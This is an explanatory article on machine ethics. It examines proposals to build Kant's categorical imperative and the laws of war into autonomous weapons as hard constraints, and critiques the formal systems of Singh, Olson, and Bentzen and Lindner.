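# Kantian Ethics and the Laws of War as Hard Constraints in Autonomous Machines

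## What does it mean to build moral and legal rules into a machine as hard constraints?

Machine ethics is the study of how machines might take moral considerations into account when they act. One long-running proposal in the field is to give a machine rules that it cannot break. Some researchers would take the rules from the moral philosophy of Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), and others from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. In both cases the rules serve as hard constraints, which are conditions that every permitted action must meet, whatever the benefit of violating them. Supporters hope that the machine's conduct would then be clearer than human conduct often is, since anyone could read the rules and the machine would have no motive to bend them.

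Both kinds of rule apply to autonomous weapon systems. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines these as weapons that, once a person has activated them, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Their sensors detect heat, shape, speed or some other signal, and a match with a stored target profile triggers the weapon. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and it includes landmines and the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) find that the US Department of Defense and many scholars use much the same definition, but they think it is too broad to be useful without refinement, since it could include even a trained combat dog.

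### A drone, a factory and a hospital

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, describes a drone under AI control that may bomb a weapons factory to end the war soon. Shrapnel from the strike would probably harm civilians in the hospital next door. Singh uses the case to show how hard it is to turn a real situation into something a logic program can read, and gives no verdict on it. The drone would be an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense if a commander launched it and nobody approved the strike before the bomb fell. The case does not specify how many patients are in the hospital, how many weapons leave the factory each week or whether a smaller bomb would be enough, and the commander might not know either.

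A strike like this would go well beyond most current practice. The ICRC reports that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where no civilians are present. A human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. The ICRC also notes growing military interest in using them against more kinds of targets and in more settings.

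### Kant's categorical imperative

Kant used the term "hypothetical imperative" for a command that binds people only because of something they want, such as "leave now if you want to catch the train." A categorical imperative binds people whatever they want, and Kant held that all of morality rests on a single one, which he stated in several formulas. *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (Ulgen, 2017) discusses the two formulas that matter most for machines.

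Under Kant's Formula of Universal Law, a person must act only on a maxim that he or she can at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle an agent acts on. Singh, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, divides it into the circumstances, the act and the goal. In Singh's example, someone short of money borrows on a promise he does not mean to keep, because it is an easy way to get cash. If everyone acted on this maxim, lenders would stop lending and the false promise would no longer bring in any money. The maxim would defeat itself, so Kant's test forbids it.

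The test applies to the whole maxim, not just the act, so the wording of the maxim matters a great deal. Singh suggests that the drone's maxim would be to bomb a factory next to a hospital, when at war, to end the war soon. If the words "next to a hospital" are left out, the machine tests a different maxim. Singh calls choosing which circumstances to include a central challenge in Kantian ethics and says that it takes knowledge of the social context.

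The Formula of Humanity requires people to treat persons always also as ends, and never merely as means. The word "merely" matters because the formula permits some ways of using people as means. A passenger may use a taxi driver as a means of getting home, since the driver has agreed to the trip for his own reasons. A borrower who lies to a lender uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender has no chance to agree to what is really going on.

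Kant also divides duties into perfect and imperfect ones. A perfect duty, such as the duty not to make false promises, requires or forbids particular acts. An imperfect duty requires a person to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others or the development of one's own talents, but leaves open when, how and how much to pursue it. Perfect duties look like hard constraints, but imperfect duties are awkward to write that way. No single refusal to help breaks the duty to help others, yet someone who never helps anyone has failed in it.

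### The law of armed conflict

IHL covers how the parties to a conflict fight. A separate body of law, which includes the UN Charter, covers whether a state may go to war at all, so a weapon could comply with every rule of IHL in a war that its owner had no right to start. According to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026), three principles govern the fighting and bind all parties in all armed conflicts.

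Distinction means that parties may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object counts as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions require those who plan or carry out an attack to verify the target, keep civilian harm as low as feasible, warn civilians whom the attack may affect, and cancel the attack if it turns out to breach distinction or proportionality.

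A working weapons factory would ordinarily qualify as a military objective. The hospital has special protection, and an attack aimed at it would be unlawful in all but exceptional circumstances, but the drone is aiming at the factory. The principle of distinction therefore does not rule out the strike. Whether it is lawful depends on proportionality and precautions, the parts of the law that require the most estimation.

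The ICRC holds that obligations under the laws of war bind humans, who may use software to estimate blast radius or collateral damage but must make the legal assessment themselves. If that is right, building the rules into a weapon may help its commander obey the law, but the weapon cannot do so on the commander's behalf.

### Hard constraints and weighted costs

Designers can also give a machine a weaker form of a rule, as a penalty that the machine weighs against benefits. For example, suppose the drone can bomb now, which is worth 10 points of military value, or wait, which is worth 3. Its designers have given it a crude rule, stricter than the actual law, against any strike that damages a hospital, and bombing now would break that rule.

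| | Bomb now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | 10 | 3 |
| Breaks the rule? | Yes | No |
| Score if a breach costs 6 points | 10 − 6 = 4 | 3 |
| Score under a hard constraint | Excluded | 3 |

If breaking the rule only carries a weighted penalty, the drone bombs, because bombing scores 4 points and waiting scores 3. If the rule is a hard constraint, the drone waits. Designers who dislike the first result can raise the penalty to 8 points, so that waiting wins by 3 to 2, but the drone would still bomb a target worth more than 11 points.

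A program with weighted penalties generally picks the action *a* with the highest V(*a*) − *w*·B(*a*), where V is the value of the action, B is 1 if the action breaks the rule and 0 if it does not, and *w* is the penalty for a breach. A large enough V will outweigh any finite *w* the designers choose. A program with a hard constraint first removes every action for which B(*a*) = 1, then picks the action with the highest V from the rest.

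Act utilitarianism is the best-known moral theory based on weighing outcomes. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) defines an action as obligatory under this theory if and only if it produces more utility than any alternative. Kant's perfect duties are instead hard constraints, because a good outcome does not make it permissible to act on a maxim that fails Kant's test.

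IHL combines filters with weighing. The Swedish aid organisation Diakonia explains in its guide to the conduct of hostilities that an attack that violates distinction is unlawful regardless of proportionality. That rule is a filter, like the one in the table. Proportionality is also a prohibition, because an attack is unlawful if the harm is found to be excessive. But that finding requires comparing harm with military advantage, so a bigger advantage can make an otherwise unlawful strike lawful. A programmer who encodes proportionality as a hard constraint therefore has to include the weighing in the constraint, and still needs numbers for harm and advantage.

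Logicians write such constraints in deontic logic, which adds three operators to ordinary logic. O*p* means that *p* is obligatory, P*p* that it is permitted and F*p* that it is forbidden. Any one of them can define the other two, and Blackson (2019) notes in *Prohibitions in Machines Ethics* that the same is true of the everyday words "right", "wrong" and "obligatory". Forbidding something makes its absence obligatory, so F*p* is the same as O¬*p* (the sign ¬ means "not"), and P*p* is the same as ¬O¬*p*. Rules of war nearly always depend on circumstances, so Singh uses a version with a two-place operator, O{A|B}, which means that A is obligatory in context B. An obligation in this logic can lapse when the context changes, such as when a factory that the drone may bomb becomes a shelter for refugees.

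If a program fails to derive "forbidden" from its rules, that does not show the act is morally or legally permitted, because the rules may not cover the case. Its designers have to decide in advance whether the machine should go ahead or hold fire when no rule covers the case.

### Where the proposal came from

The Kantian and legal versions of this idea began a year or two apart, for different reasons. In *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), Powers, a philosopher at the University of Delaware, argued that rule-based theories such as Kant's suit machines because their judgements have a computational structure. On one reading of the categorical imperative, a machine could sort possible actions into the forbidden, the permissible and the obligatory by checking whether the maxim behind each is consistent. Powers recognised that this check might be vacuous, catching only maxims that contradict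 themselves outright. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006, reprinted 2011) develops the idea further, mainly on the grounds that rules are "computationally tractable". Powers wrote that it would be no slight to the machine if it achieved only an imitation of ethical deliberation, since a great many humans may do no better.

The tractability of Kantian ethics is a smaller advantage than it sounds. Powers contrasts Kant with the utilitarian tradition, which treats ethics as arithmetic, and arithmetic is what computers do best. The hard part of the utilitarian calculation is forecasting the effects of each action on everyone. Singh argues in Kant's favour that a Kantian test needs comparatively little information about the world. That seems right for lying promises, but less obviously so for the drone, whose maxim refers to a hospital and the end of a war. Researchers are still working on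 the logic, and *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) offers a new formal system for the Formula of Universal Law.

In 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a three-part project to the US Army Research Office. He received a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The first year went to a survey of opinion on lethal robots, the second to design and the third to building and testing a prototype. From 2007 he published plans for a robot that would follow the laws of war. The plans included a component called the ethical governor, which checks each proposed use of lethal force against coded rules and blocks those that fail.

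Arkin's reason, given in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), was that soldiers break the law of war under stress and that training does not stop them. He relied on a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking people or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Anger roughly doubled the likelihood of unethical behaviour.

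Arkin argued that a robot has no need to protect itself and so no need to shoot first. He added that it can work without fear or anger, and that its designers can keep it from explaining away evidence that contradicts its expectations. He thought it could do better than people, though not perfectly. He also listed unsolved problems, including how to turn the treaties into a form a machine can reason with and how to make a machine tell combatants from noncombatants.

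These figures are fairly strong evidence that soldiers often fail to follow the rules, but much weaker evidence about whether the rules are clear. One finding in the report that does bear on clarity is that 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines, despite their ethics training, said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. A machine without anger may solve the problem of soldiers kicking prisoners, but whether it can help a soldier who does not know what to do depends on the cause of his uncertainty.

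### Five kinds of grey zone

A grey zone is a case in which the accepted rules and the available facts do not settle what ought to be done. The soldier who kicks a prisoner is not in a grey zone, because he can know that kicking prisoners is forbidden. Grey zones have several sources, and addressing one source may not help with another. The following list of sources is a working list, not an established taxonomy.

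- Vague terms. The rule applies, but one of its words has no sharp edge. Everyone may agree that the bomb would probably injure six patients and halt production for a month, and still disagree about whether six injuries are "excessive".
- Conflicting rules. Two accepted rules apply and no available act satisfies both. The commander may have a duty to protect a town that the factory's weapons will hit tomorrow, and a duty not to harm the patients next door.
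- Uncertain facts. The rules would give an answer if someone knew the facts. Perhaps the staff evacuated the hospital last night, or perhaps the factory stopped making weapons in the spring and now makes tractors. The ICRC asks for "reasonable certainty" about the status of a target, which still leaves someone to decide how much certainty is reasonable.
- Latitude among permitted acts. Several acts pass every rule, and the rules do not choose between them. IHL permits attacks on military objectives and does not oblige anyone to make them, so even if the strike on the factory is lawful, the commander may also hold fire. Kant's imperfect duties leave the same kind of room.
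- Disagreement about which rules are right. A utilitarian may favour the strike because it would save more lives than it costs. Ulgen holds that Kantian rules do not depend on that sort of calculation, and a pacifist would refuse the strike even if it passed every test in IHL. These people could agree about each fact of the case, and about the meaning of every word in the treaties, and still want different rules in the drone.

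## Can a program run Kant's test of universal law?

Programs that run a version of Kant's test have existed since at least 2007. They produce verdicts on lying and murder, and a computer can check some of the proofs line by line. But a program can find a contradiction only after someone has specified what the agent is doing, why, and what would happen if everyone did the same. In the published examples, the verdicts depend mostly on these inputs, and some of the proofs hardly use the idea of a universal law.

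### Powers's three readings

Powers considered three ways to turn the categorical imperative into something a machine could compute: mere consistency, commonsense practical reasoning and coherency.

On the mere consistency reading, the machine takes one maxim at a time, adds the facts and looks for a contradiction. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, pair this reading with deontic logic. But as Powers saw in 2005, mere consistency forbids almost nothing. For example, "Everyone short of money makes a false promise" does not contradict "I am short of money and make a false promise." To get a contradiction, the programmer has to add a premise about lenders, such as that they stop lending once nobody keeps promises. Powers suggested adding subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules, but then the verdict depends on which ones the programmer adds.

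Commonsense practical reasoning needs a non-monotonic logic, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of facts still follows when more facts are added. A machine might assume by default that a lender will believe a borrower's promise to repay, then drop that assumption when given the fact that this borrower has defaulted three times.

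Under coherency, the machine keeps a set of maxims and checks whether a new one fits with them. This resembles belief revision, the study of how to update a set of beliefs when a new one conflicts with it. Dyoub and colleagues find it unclear how the machine would carry out the update. The initial maxims would also matter, because a machine that started with bad ones might reject good ones that didn't fit with them.

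Powers built none of the three. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Bentzen and Lindner, 2018) still described formalizing the universal law test as, in effect, "an open problem" and worked on the Formula of Humanity instead.

### What counts as a contradiction

John Stuart Mill complained that Kant never finds a contradiction in everyone adopting immoral rules, and shows only that nobody would choose the consequences. *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (Korsgaard, 1985) compares three accounts of what the contradiction might be.

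On the logical reading, the act becomes inconceivable once everyone does it. If everyone in need made false promises to repay, lending on a promise would die out, so people would be constantly making a kind of promise that no longer existed. This reading works for acts that depend on a convention, but it works less well for violence, which depends only on the laws of nature. In Korsgaard's example, a mother kills children who cry at night more than average so that she can get enough sleep. A world where every mother did this would be horrible, but it is still conceivable.

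On the teleological reading, the maxim could not be a law in a system of nature where instincts, organs and types of action have purposes. A programmer who adopted this reading would need a list of natural purposes, and an uncontroversial list seems hard to find.

On the practical reading, a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone used it for that purpose, because the agent would then be willing the failure of his or her own plan. False promises fail in this way, and Singh argues that the tired mother's maxim does too. She wants to sleep, so she must want to be alive, but if all mothers killed loud children, her own mother might have killed her in infancy.

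Korsgaard defends the practical reading mainly on philosophical grounds, since Kant's wording gives some support to all three readings. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, replies that the logical reading is more faithful to the text and that Korsgaard misunderstands how Kant uses teleology. The two most developed formal systems use the practical reading, which suits programmers because they can state a purpose and some causal facts, then check whether the act still achieves the purpose.

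Korsgaard also requires that the test not rely on an idea of rational willing that already has moral content. If "rational" meant "opposed to bad consequences", it would be easy to find a contradiction in any harmful maxim, but the argument would be circular. A program's test can become circular in the same way when a programmer supplies the background facts.

### Two early attempts

In 1976 the philosopher Moshe Kroy published a partial formalization of Kant's first two formulas. His version of the universal law is roughly that an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. This forbids people from making exceptions for themselves, but it does not forbid lying, because a world where everyone may lie satisfies the rule.

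In *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, Ganascia (2007) went further and ran a program on whether you may lie to a murderer at the door who asks where your friend is hiding, a question Kant had argued over with the French writer Benjamin Constant. In the Kantian program, if "I" adopt lying as my answer, everyone else may adopt it too. Another rule removes trust from anyone who adopts lying, and a last constraint rejects every solution in which nobody is left to trust. The only remaining solution is to tell the truth, which leads to the friend's death.

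Ganascia added the requirement that somebody be trustworthy as a condition on an "ideal world". It does not follow from the facts about murderers or promises. The program also cannot record who is listening, because Ganascia took Kant to regard speech as a public act, so it treats a lie to a murderer and a lie to a bank manager as the same act. Ganascia's program for Constant's theory can record the listener and includes a principle that some listeners do not deserve the truth. Every solution it finds involves lying.

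### Singh's system

Singh reached the opposite verdict, that Kant's test permits the lie to the murderer. The system grew out of Singh's bachelor's thesis at Harvard, and the paper describing it won the Best Paper Award at KI 2022, Germany's national AI conference.

Singh's program runs in Isabelle, an interactive theorem prover. A person writes definitions and assumptions, and the software searches for a proof and checks every step. Singh added about 100 lines to an existing Isabelle version of the two-place deontic logic, with the Formula of Universal Law as a new axiom. Nitpick, a companion tool that looks for counterexamples, found one showing that the Formula does not follow from the base logic. It also found a model in which the Formula and the other axioms are all true, so adding the Formula does not make the logic inconsistent.

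A maxim is a triple (C, A, G), read as "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". The other definitions refer to "worlds", which are complete ways things might be.

| Term | Singh's definition |
|---|---|
| Person *s* wills the maxim | At every world, if C holds, then *s* does A |
| The maxim is effective for *s* | At every world, G holds if and only if *s* wills the maxim |
| The maxim is not universalisable | If everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective for *s* |
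| Formula of Universal Law | If a well-formed maxim is not universalisable, it is prohibited |

The standard for effectiveness is strict because the goal must come about when the agent wills the maxim and must not come about otherwise. If the drone's war would also end soon because the enemy government falls, bombing the factory would not count as effective, even if the bombing would end the war too.

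Singh first applied the system to lies and jokes. Both are knowing falsehoods, but only a lie's goal requires someone to believe it. Singh adds a "convention of trust", under which nobody believes a statement if everyone utters it falsely. The intended argument is that if everyone lied about something, nobody would believe it, so the liar's goal would fail but the joker's would not.

For the murderer at the door, Singh borrows Korsgaard's answer from a later article. The murderer hides his plan and assumes you do not know who he is, so the relevant maxim is to lie to a liar. Even if everyone lied to murderers at the door, this one would still believe you, because he thinks you do not know he is a murderer. Korsgaard accepts that the argument does not cover a murderer who announces his intentions. She thinks you should refuse to answer him.

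For this argument, Singh explicitly assumes that the murderer will not search the house if he believes the victim is out, that people do not believe statements they think are lies, and that when a maxim is universal, people expect others to act on it.

### What the Isabelle proofs use

Isabelle's proof about the murderer uses none of those three assumptions. It uses only two technical ones, that the murderer's own maxim is well formed and that there is a murderer at the door. Singh notes this in a code comment, explaining that the common-sense assumptions are too weak to generate a prohibition. So the verdict matches Korsgaard's, but the proof does not reproduce her reasoning.

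The proof that lying is wrong has a similar gap. It uses the assumptions that the maxim has three parts, is well formed and has circumstances that hold, but not the definition of a lie or the convention of trust. The same proof would therefore work for a maxim that had nothing to do with lying.

The cause appears to be the definition of "well formed". Singh added it after finding that the Formula led to inconsistency when applied to maxims like "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", where the circumstances already contain the act and the goal. As printed, a maxim is well formed if "C implies G" and "C implies that *s* does A" are both false at every world. In this logic, "C implies G" is false only where C is true and G is false.

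The maxim "When a child is drowning, throw her a rope to save her" is well formed only if, at every world, the child is drowning, she is not saved and the agent does not throw the rope. The agent then never wills the maxim, so there is no world where everyone wills it. The statement "if everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective" is therefore true, because its first half is never true. As a result, the rescue counts as not universalisable, and the Formula prohibits it. The same reasoning prohibits every other well-formed maxim.

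That includes the joke and the lie to the murderer, which Isabelle proved permissible. If "permissible" has its usual meaning of "not prohibited", the assumptions of those two proofs contradict the Formula, and a theorem prover can derive anything from a contradiction. The repair looks easy, since it would be enough to require some world where the circumstances hold without the goal and some world where they hold without the act. But someone would have to redo the proofs, and the new proofs would have to depend on the assumption about trust.

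Singh also tested the system on eight properties that a Kantian theory should have, and compared it with the plain deontic logic and an Isabelle version of Kroy's formula.

| Test | Plain logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Formula adds something to the base logic | No | Yes | Yes |
| What is obligatory for one person is obligatory for all | No | Yes | Yes |
| Obligations never contradict each other | No | No | Yes |
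| A duty to do A and B is the same as a duty to do A plus a duty to do B | No | No | Yes |
| It prohibits acts that not everyone could do | No | No | Yes |
| It judges whole maxims, not bare acts | No | No | Yes |
| It can prohibit acts that rest on a convention | No | No | Yes |
| It can prohibit natural acts such as killing | No | No | Yes |
| Tests passed | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The comparison shows that Kroy's formula leaves out much of what Kantians want. It is weaker evidence that Singh's version gets cases right. Singh used the eight tests as a guide while writing the system, so a perfect score is not surprising. None of the tests requires the system to permit an innocent maxim, and a system that prohibited everything would easily pass the last two.

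### Olson's logic of universal law

In April 2026 Taylor Olson, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, published a different system, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*. FULL is meant to judge an act together with its purpose. Designers would supply only non-moral facts and would not have to list moral rules in advance. Olson works out the proofs on paper and does not report a program that runs them.

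FULL adds these expressions to ordinary logic:

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Does(*a*, *b*) | Agent *a* does *b* |
| Causes(*p*, *q*) | Doing or omitting something, *p*, makes *q* true |
| Wills(*a*, *q*) | Agent *a* wills that *q* be true |
| For(*p*, *q*) | The maxim "I will do *p* to achieve *q*" |
| Perm, Imp, Obl | The maxim is permissible, impermissible or obligatory |

Six rules govern them.

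- R1: If *p* causes *q*, then *q* is true whenever *p* is.
- R2: Nobody who wills *q* also wills not-*q*.
- R3: If *p* implies *q*, anyone who wills *p* also wills *q*.
- R4: Willing has preconditions, such as being alive.
- R5: Anyone who acts on "*p* for *q*" does *p* and wills *q*.
- R6: If a rational agent acts on "*p* for *q*", then *p* causes *q*.

To test a maxim, the program would turn it into a universal law by replacing the names in it with variables. It would then check whether a contradiction follows from the agent willing both the law and the maxim. If one does, the maxim is impermissible, and otherwise it is permissible.

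Olson's main example is Karli, who wants to travel and is thinking of borrowing the money from her friend Jan on a false promise to repay. The universal law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The proof needs three background facts:

- B1: Someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- B2: A promise to repay gets a person travel money only if the other party believes it.
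- B3: People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof then runs as follows.

1. Karli wills the universal law.
2. By B1, someone else wants travel money, and under the law that person makes a false promise. By R3, Karli wills that someone makes a false promise.
3. By B3, nobody believes promises to repay once someone makes a false one. By R3, Karli wills that nobody believes them.
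4. By B2, promises that nobody believes do not get anyone travel money. By R3, Karli wills that promises do not get anyone travel money.
5. Karli's promise to Jan is one of those promises, so she wills that it does not get her travel money.
6. By R2, she does not will that it does.
7. Karli also wills to act on her maxim. By R6 and R3, she wills that her false promise gets her travel money.
8. Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

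Each line follows, but B3 is far too strong, because it implies that a single false promise by anyone would destroy everyone's belief in promises. Real lenders often meet false promises and keep lending. Korsgaard argues more generally that a practice can survive if people sometimes break its rules but not if everyone does, though she finds it hard to say exactly what a practice needs to exist.

B3 also makes the universal law unnecessary. By R5, acting on the maxim means making the false promise, so in willing her maxim Karli already wills that someone makes one. The proof can start there, skip lines 1 and 2, and reach the same contradiction without B1, the law, or Kant's question of what would happen if everyone did it. If the background facts include even one false promise by anyone, B3 and B2 imply that no promise can bring in travel money, and FULL then forbids even a sincere promise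 made to get some.

Olson recognises that promising survives occasional failures, which "all" and "some" cannot express, and plans to add quantifiers for "few" and "most". If people stopped believing promises only when most borrowers lied, Karli's one lie would not end the practice, and the argument would need the universal law to show that the practice ends.

### Murder, surgery and leisure

The murder example does use the universal law. Karli considers murdering Jan, a rival candidate, to get a job and hold it securely. The background facts are that someone else wants to be hired over Karli, and that murdering rivals secures the job only if the murderer isn't murdered too. If everyone with this purpose murdered their rivals, somebody would murder Karli, and her plan would fail.

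The word "securely" matters much here. A murderer who only wants to be hired might get the job and die the next day, having achieved his purpose. One who wants revenge and does not mind dying has even less to fear from a world in which everyone acts as he does.

Olson contrasts the murder with surgery. A surgeon also cuts someone with a knife, but the maxim of cutting a willing patient to save her life passes, because the operation would still save her life if every surgeon did the same. A simple rule against harm would wrongly forbid it. But the argument doesn't depend on the patient's willingness, since cutting an unwilling patient can also save her life, and still would if every surgeon did it. To forbid that operation, the designers would have to add a fact, such as that people would avoid hospitals, and they would probably look for one only because they already thought the operation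 was wrong.

The third example is a maxim of never helping anyone so as to have time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody would help anybody. Olson adds that every rational agent needs someone's help to stay alive, for example as an infant or when ill. Karli therefore wills a world in which she is not alive, while R4 requires her to be alive to will anything. Kantians call this a contradiction in the will, and it creates an imperfect duty. The false promise and the murder produce contradictions in conception, which create perfect duties. FULL can distinguish the two kinds of contradiction by their form, and Singh's system has no comparable distinction.

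FULL is meant to capture purposes as well as acts, but its only positive duty has the wrong purpose. A maxim is defined as obligatory when omitting the act for the same purpose is impermissible. Since it is impermissible for Karli, for the sake of leisure, never to help anyone, it is obligatory for her to help someone for the sake of leisure. Olson sums this up as "karli must help some agent(s)", but the formula keeps the purpose. By R6, a rational Karli who acted on it would help people because doing so gives her more free time, whereas Kant's duty is to make other people's happiness one's end.

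Permission is also hard to compute. In FULL a maxim is permissible when no contradiction follows from it, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can always settle such questions in first-order logic, which FULL contains, so a search might go on forever. Olson adds a default that a maxim is impermissible if nobody can prove it permissible. This default could produce conflicting duties if a program treated every search that ran out of time as a failure to prove permission. Suppose it ran out of time on both bombing the factory for some purpose and not bombing it for the same purpose. Both maxims would then be impermissible, and because FULL makes an act obligatory when omitting it is impermissible, bombing would be both forbidden and obligatory.

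### Where the moral content comes from

Olson says that FULL needs no built-in moral intuition, and none of the background facts is itself a moral rule. "People need help when they are ill" is an ordinary fact about people, and Singh's convention of trust is an ordinary, though simplified, claim about belief. Both systems do better here than Ganascia's program, in which the demand for a trustworthy person is openly an ideal.

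The moral judgement lies mostly in selecting what goes into the proof. Someone has to decide that a job must be secure and that the loss of trust is worth mentioning, and these decisions can settle the verdict before the proof begins. Philosophers working through Kant's examples make the same kind of choices, but they usually know which answer they are trying to reach, whereas a machine facing a new case would have no such answer to guide it.

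The programs are still useful, because writing out B3 in full makes it easy to see that it is false. This is harder to notice in a paragraph about what would happen if everyone lied. Singh presents this openness as an advantage over systems that learn moral judgements from examples, because Isabelle can list the facts behind a conclusion. The list also shows that the proof about lying does not depend on anything about lies.

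### Tailoring the maxim

The tailoring objection is that an agent can make almost any act pass Kant's test by narrowing the maxim. In Singh's example, a man called John Doe adopts the maxim of lying for easy money whenever his name is John Doe. If everyone acted on it, only people called John Doe would lie, lenders would keep trusting everybody else, and the lie would probably still work. The obvious reply is that his name is irrelevant, but a program would need a definition of relevance to exclude it.

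Korsgaard partly answers this by requiring a maxim to include the agent's reason for the act, since the test examines reasons. She rejects a maxim of killing babies who weigh less than six pounds because their weight is not, by itself, recognisable as a reason to kill them. By the same standard, being called John Doe is not a reason to lie. This helps with a person, who has some understanding of why he is acting, but a drone acts on whatever description its designers or its software put into the maxim. Sanwoolu, of the University of Kansas, argues that an AI system can follow Kantian principles without being a moral agent in Kant's sense, and that the categorical imperative can guide the creation of the maxims that govern it, though somebody still has to create them.

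The result of the test can depend heavily on how the maxim is worded, as the strike on the factory shows. These are three maxims for that strike, worked out by hand on the practical reading.

| Maxim | If everyone acted on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When at war, bomb a factory next to a hospital to end the war soon | Both sides lose factories and some hospitals suffer. If losing factories shortens wars, the plan still works. | Passes |
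| When at war, bomb a factory next to a hospital to end the war soon with our own hospitals unharmed | The enemy bombs factories next to our hospitals. | Fails |
| When at war with the country that owns the Harbour Road factory, bomb that factory to end the war soon with our own hospitals unharmed | Everyone at war with that country bombs one factory, and our hospitals are safe. | Passes |

All three maxims involve the same bomb, factory and patients. The first maxim passes even though it mentions the hospital, because the harm to the patients does not stop the war from ending. If bombing hospitals made enemies fight longer, the maxim would fail, but the harm to the patients would still matter only because it prolonged the war. The second maxim fails because it would endanger the attacker's own hospitals. The third avoids that danger by applying to only one factory.

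Olson's system deals with some of this. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* leaves circumstances out of maxims because including them invites tailoring. FULL also replaces names with variables when it forms the universal law, so "the Harbour Road factory" would become "some factory" and the third maxim would lose its protection. But it replaces only names, so a designer could define a type of act called "bombing a brick factory built in 1962 beside a canal", and the universal law would keep the whole description. Leaving out circumstances also means that the hospital appears only if somebody writes it into the description of the act.

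Kant's test can also forbid innocent acts when the maxim is badly described. Singh discusses the maxim of marrying a man, when one is a man, in order to share one's life with him. Critics say it fails the test, since sexual reproduction would stop if all men married men. Kantians reply that the critics have misdescribed the maxim. The right one, they say, is to marry a man when one loves him, for the same purpose, and everyone could act on it. Choosing this version requires knowing that people generally marry for love, a fact about society that the test does not supply.

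Many modern Kantians turn the test into a series of steps, and according to Millgram the first is to identify the maxim of the action. Neither Singh nor Olson has automated this step. Singh says the system is not ready for deployment and would need an "input parser" to translate real situations into maxims and an output parser to turn the verdicts into instructions. Olson calls the assumption that maxims arrive properly specified "a sincere limitation". Someone could truthfully describe Karli's murder of Jan as destroying a collection of cells, and FULL might then permit it. Olson says choosing the right description probably still takes moral intuition and judgement, so FULL may reduce the need for human moral input without removing it.

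Singh suggests that future systems might use rules of thumb for "moral closeness", or machine learning, to find the right maxim. Using a learned parser would lose some of the transparency that Singh values in a theorem prover. Isabelle could still list the facts used to reach the verdict on the drone's maxim, but not show why the parser had left out the hospital.

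## Can a program tell when a person is treated merely as a means?

A program can apply a definition of "treated merely as a means" once someone has listed the agent's goals and whom each event helps or harms. The strike on the factory is a hard case for any such definition because the war would end just as soon if the hospital next door had no patients. Bentzen and Lindner, who chose the Formula of Humanity over the Formula of Universal Law, built two definitions of "means" into software. One permits the strike and the other forbids it, and small changes to the list of goals and effects can reverse either verdict.

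### Bentzen and Lindner's causal models

Bentzen and Lindner restate Kant's formula as a rule that anyone an action treats as a means, for good or ill, must also be one of its ends. The rule covers the agent too. To apply it, they describe each situation in a "Kantian causal agency model". In one of their examples, Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice thrilled.

| Part of the model | In the example |
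|---|---|
| Actions | Bob gives Alice flowers |
| Background conditions | None |
| Consequences | Alice is happy; Celia is happy |
| Causal equations | Alice is happy if Bob gives the flowers; Celia is happy if Alice is |
| Goals of the action | Celia is happy |
| Persons | Bob, Alice and Celia |
| Effects on persons | Alice's happiness affects Alice positively; Celia's affects Celia positively |

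Every event in the model either happens or does not. One event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. The definitions are then:

- An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects her positively and none affects her negatively.
- Under Reading 1, an action treats a person as a means if something that affects her also causes one of the goals. This can be the action itself or one of its consequences.
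- Under Reading 2, it treats her as a means if the action or anything it causes affects her, whether or not that contributes to a goal.
- An action is permissible if it treats as an end everyone whom it treats as a means.

Bob's gift fails, as follows.

1. The flowers make Alice happy, which affects her.
2. Her happiness causes Celia's happiness, which is Bob's goal. On both readings, the gift treats Alice as a means.
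3. Bob's only goal is Celia's happiness, which does not affect Alice. The gift therefore does not treat Alice as an end.
4. The gift is impermissible.

If Bob adds Alice's happiness to his goals, giving the same flowers becomes permissible. Bentzen and Lindner point out that utilitarianism would permit both gifts, since everyone is better off. They accept that their version is demanding, since it requires even a taxi passenger to count the driver's earnings among the goals of the trip.

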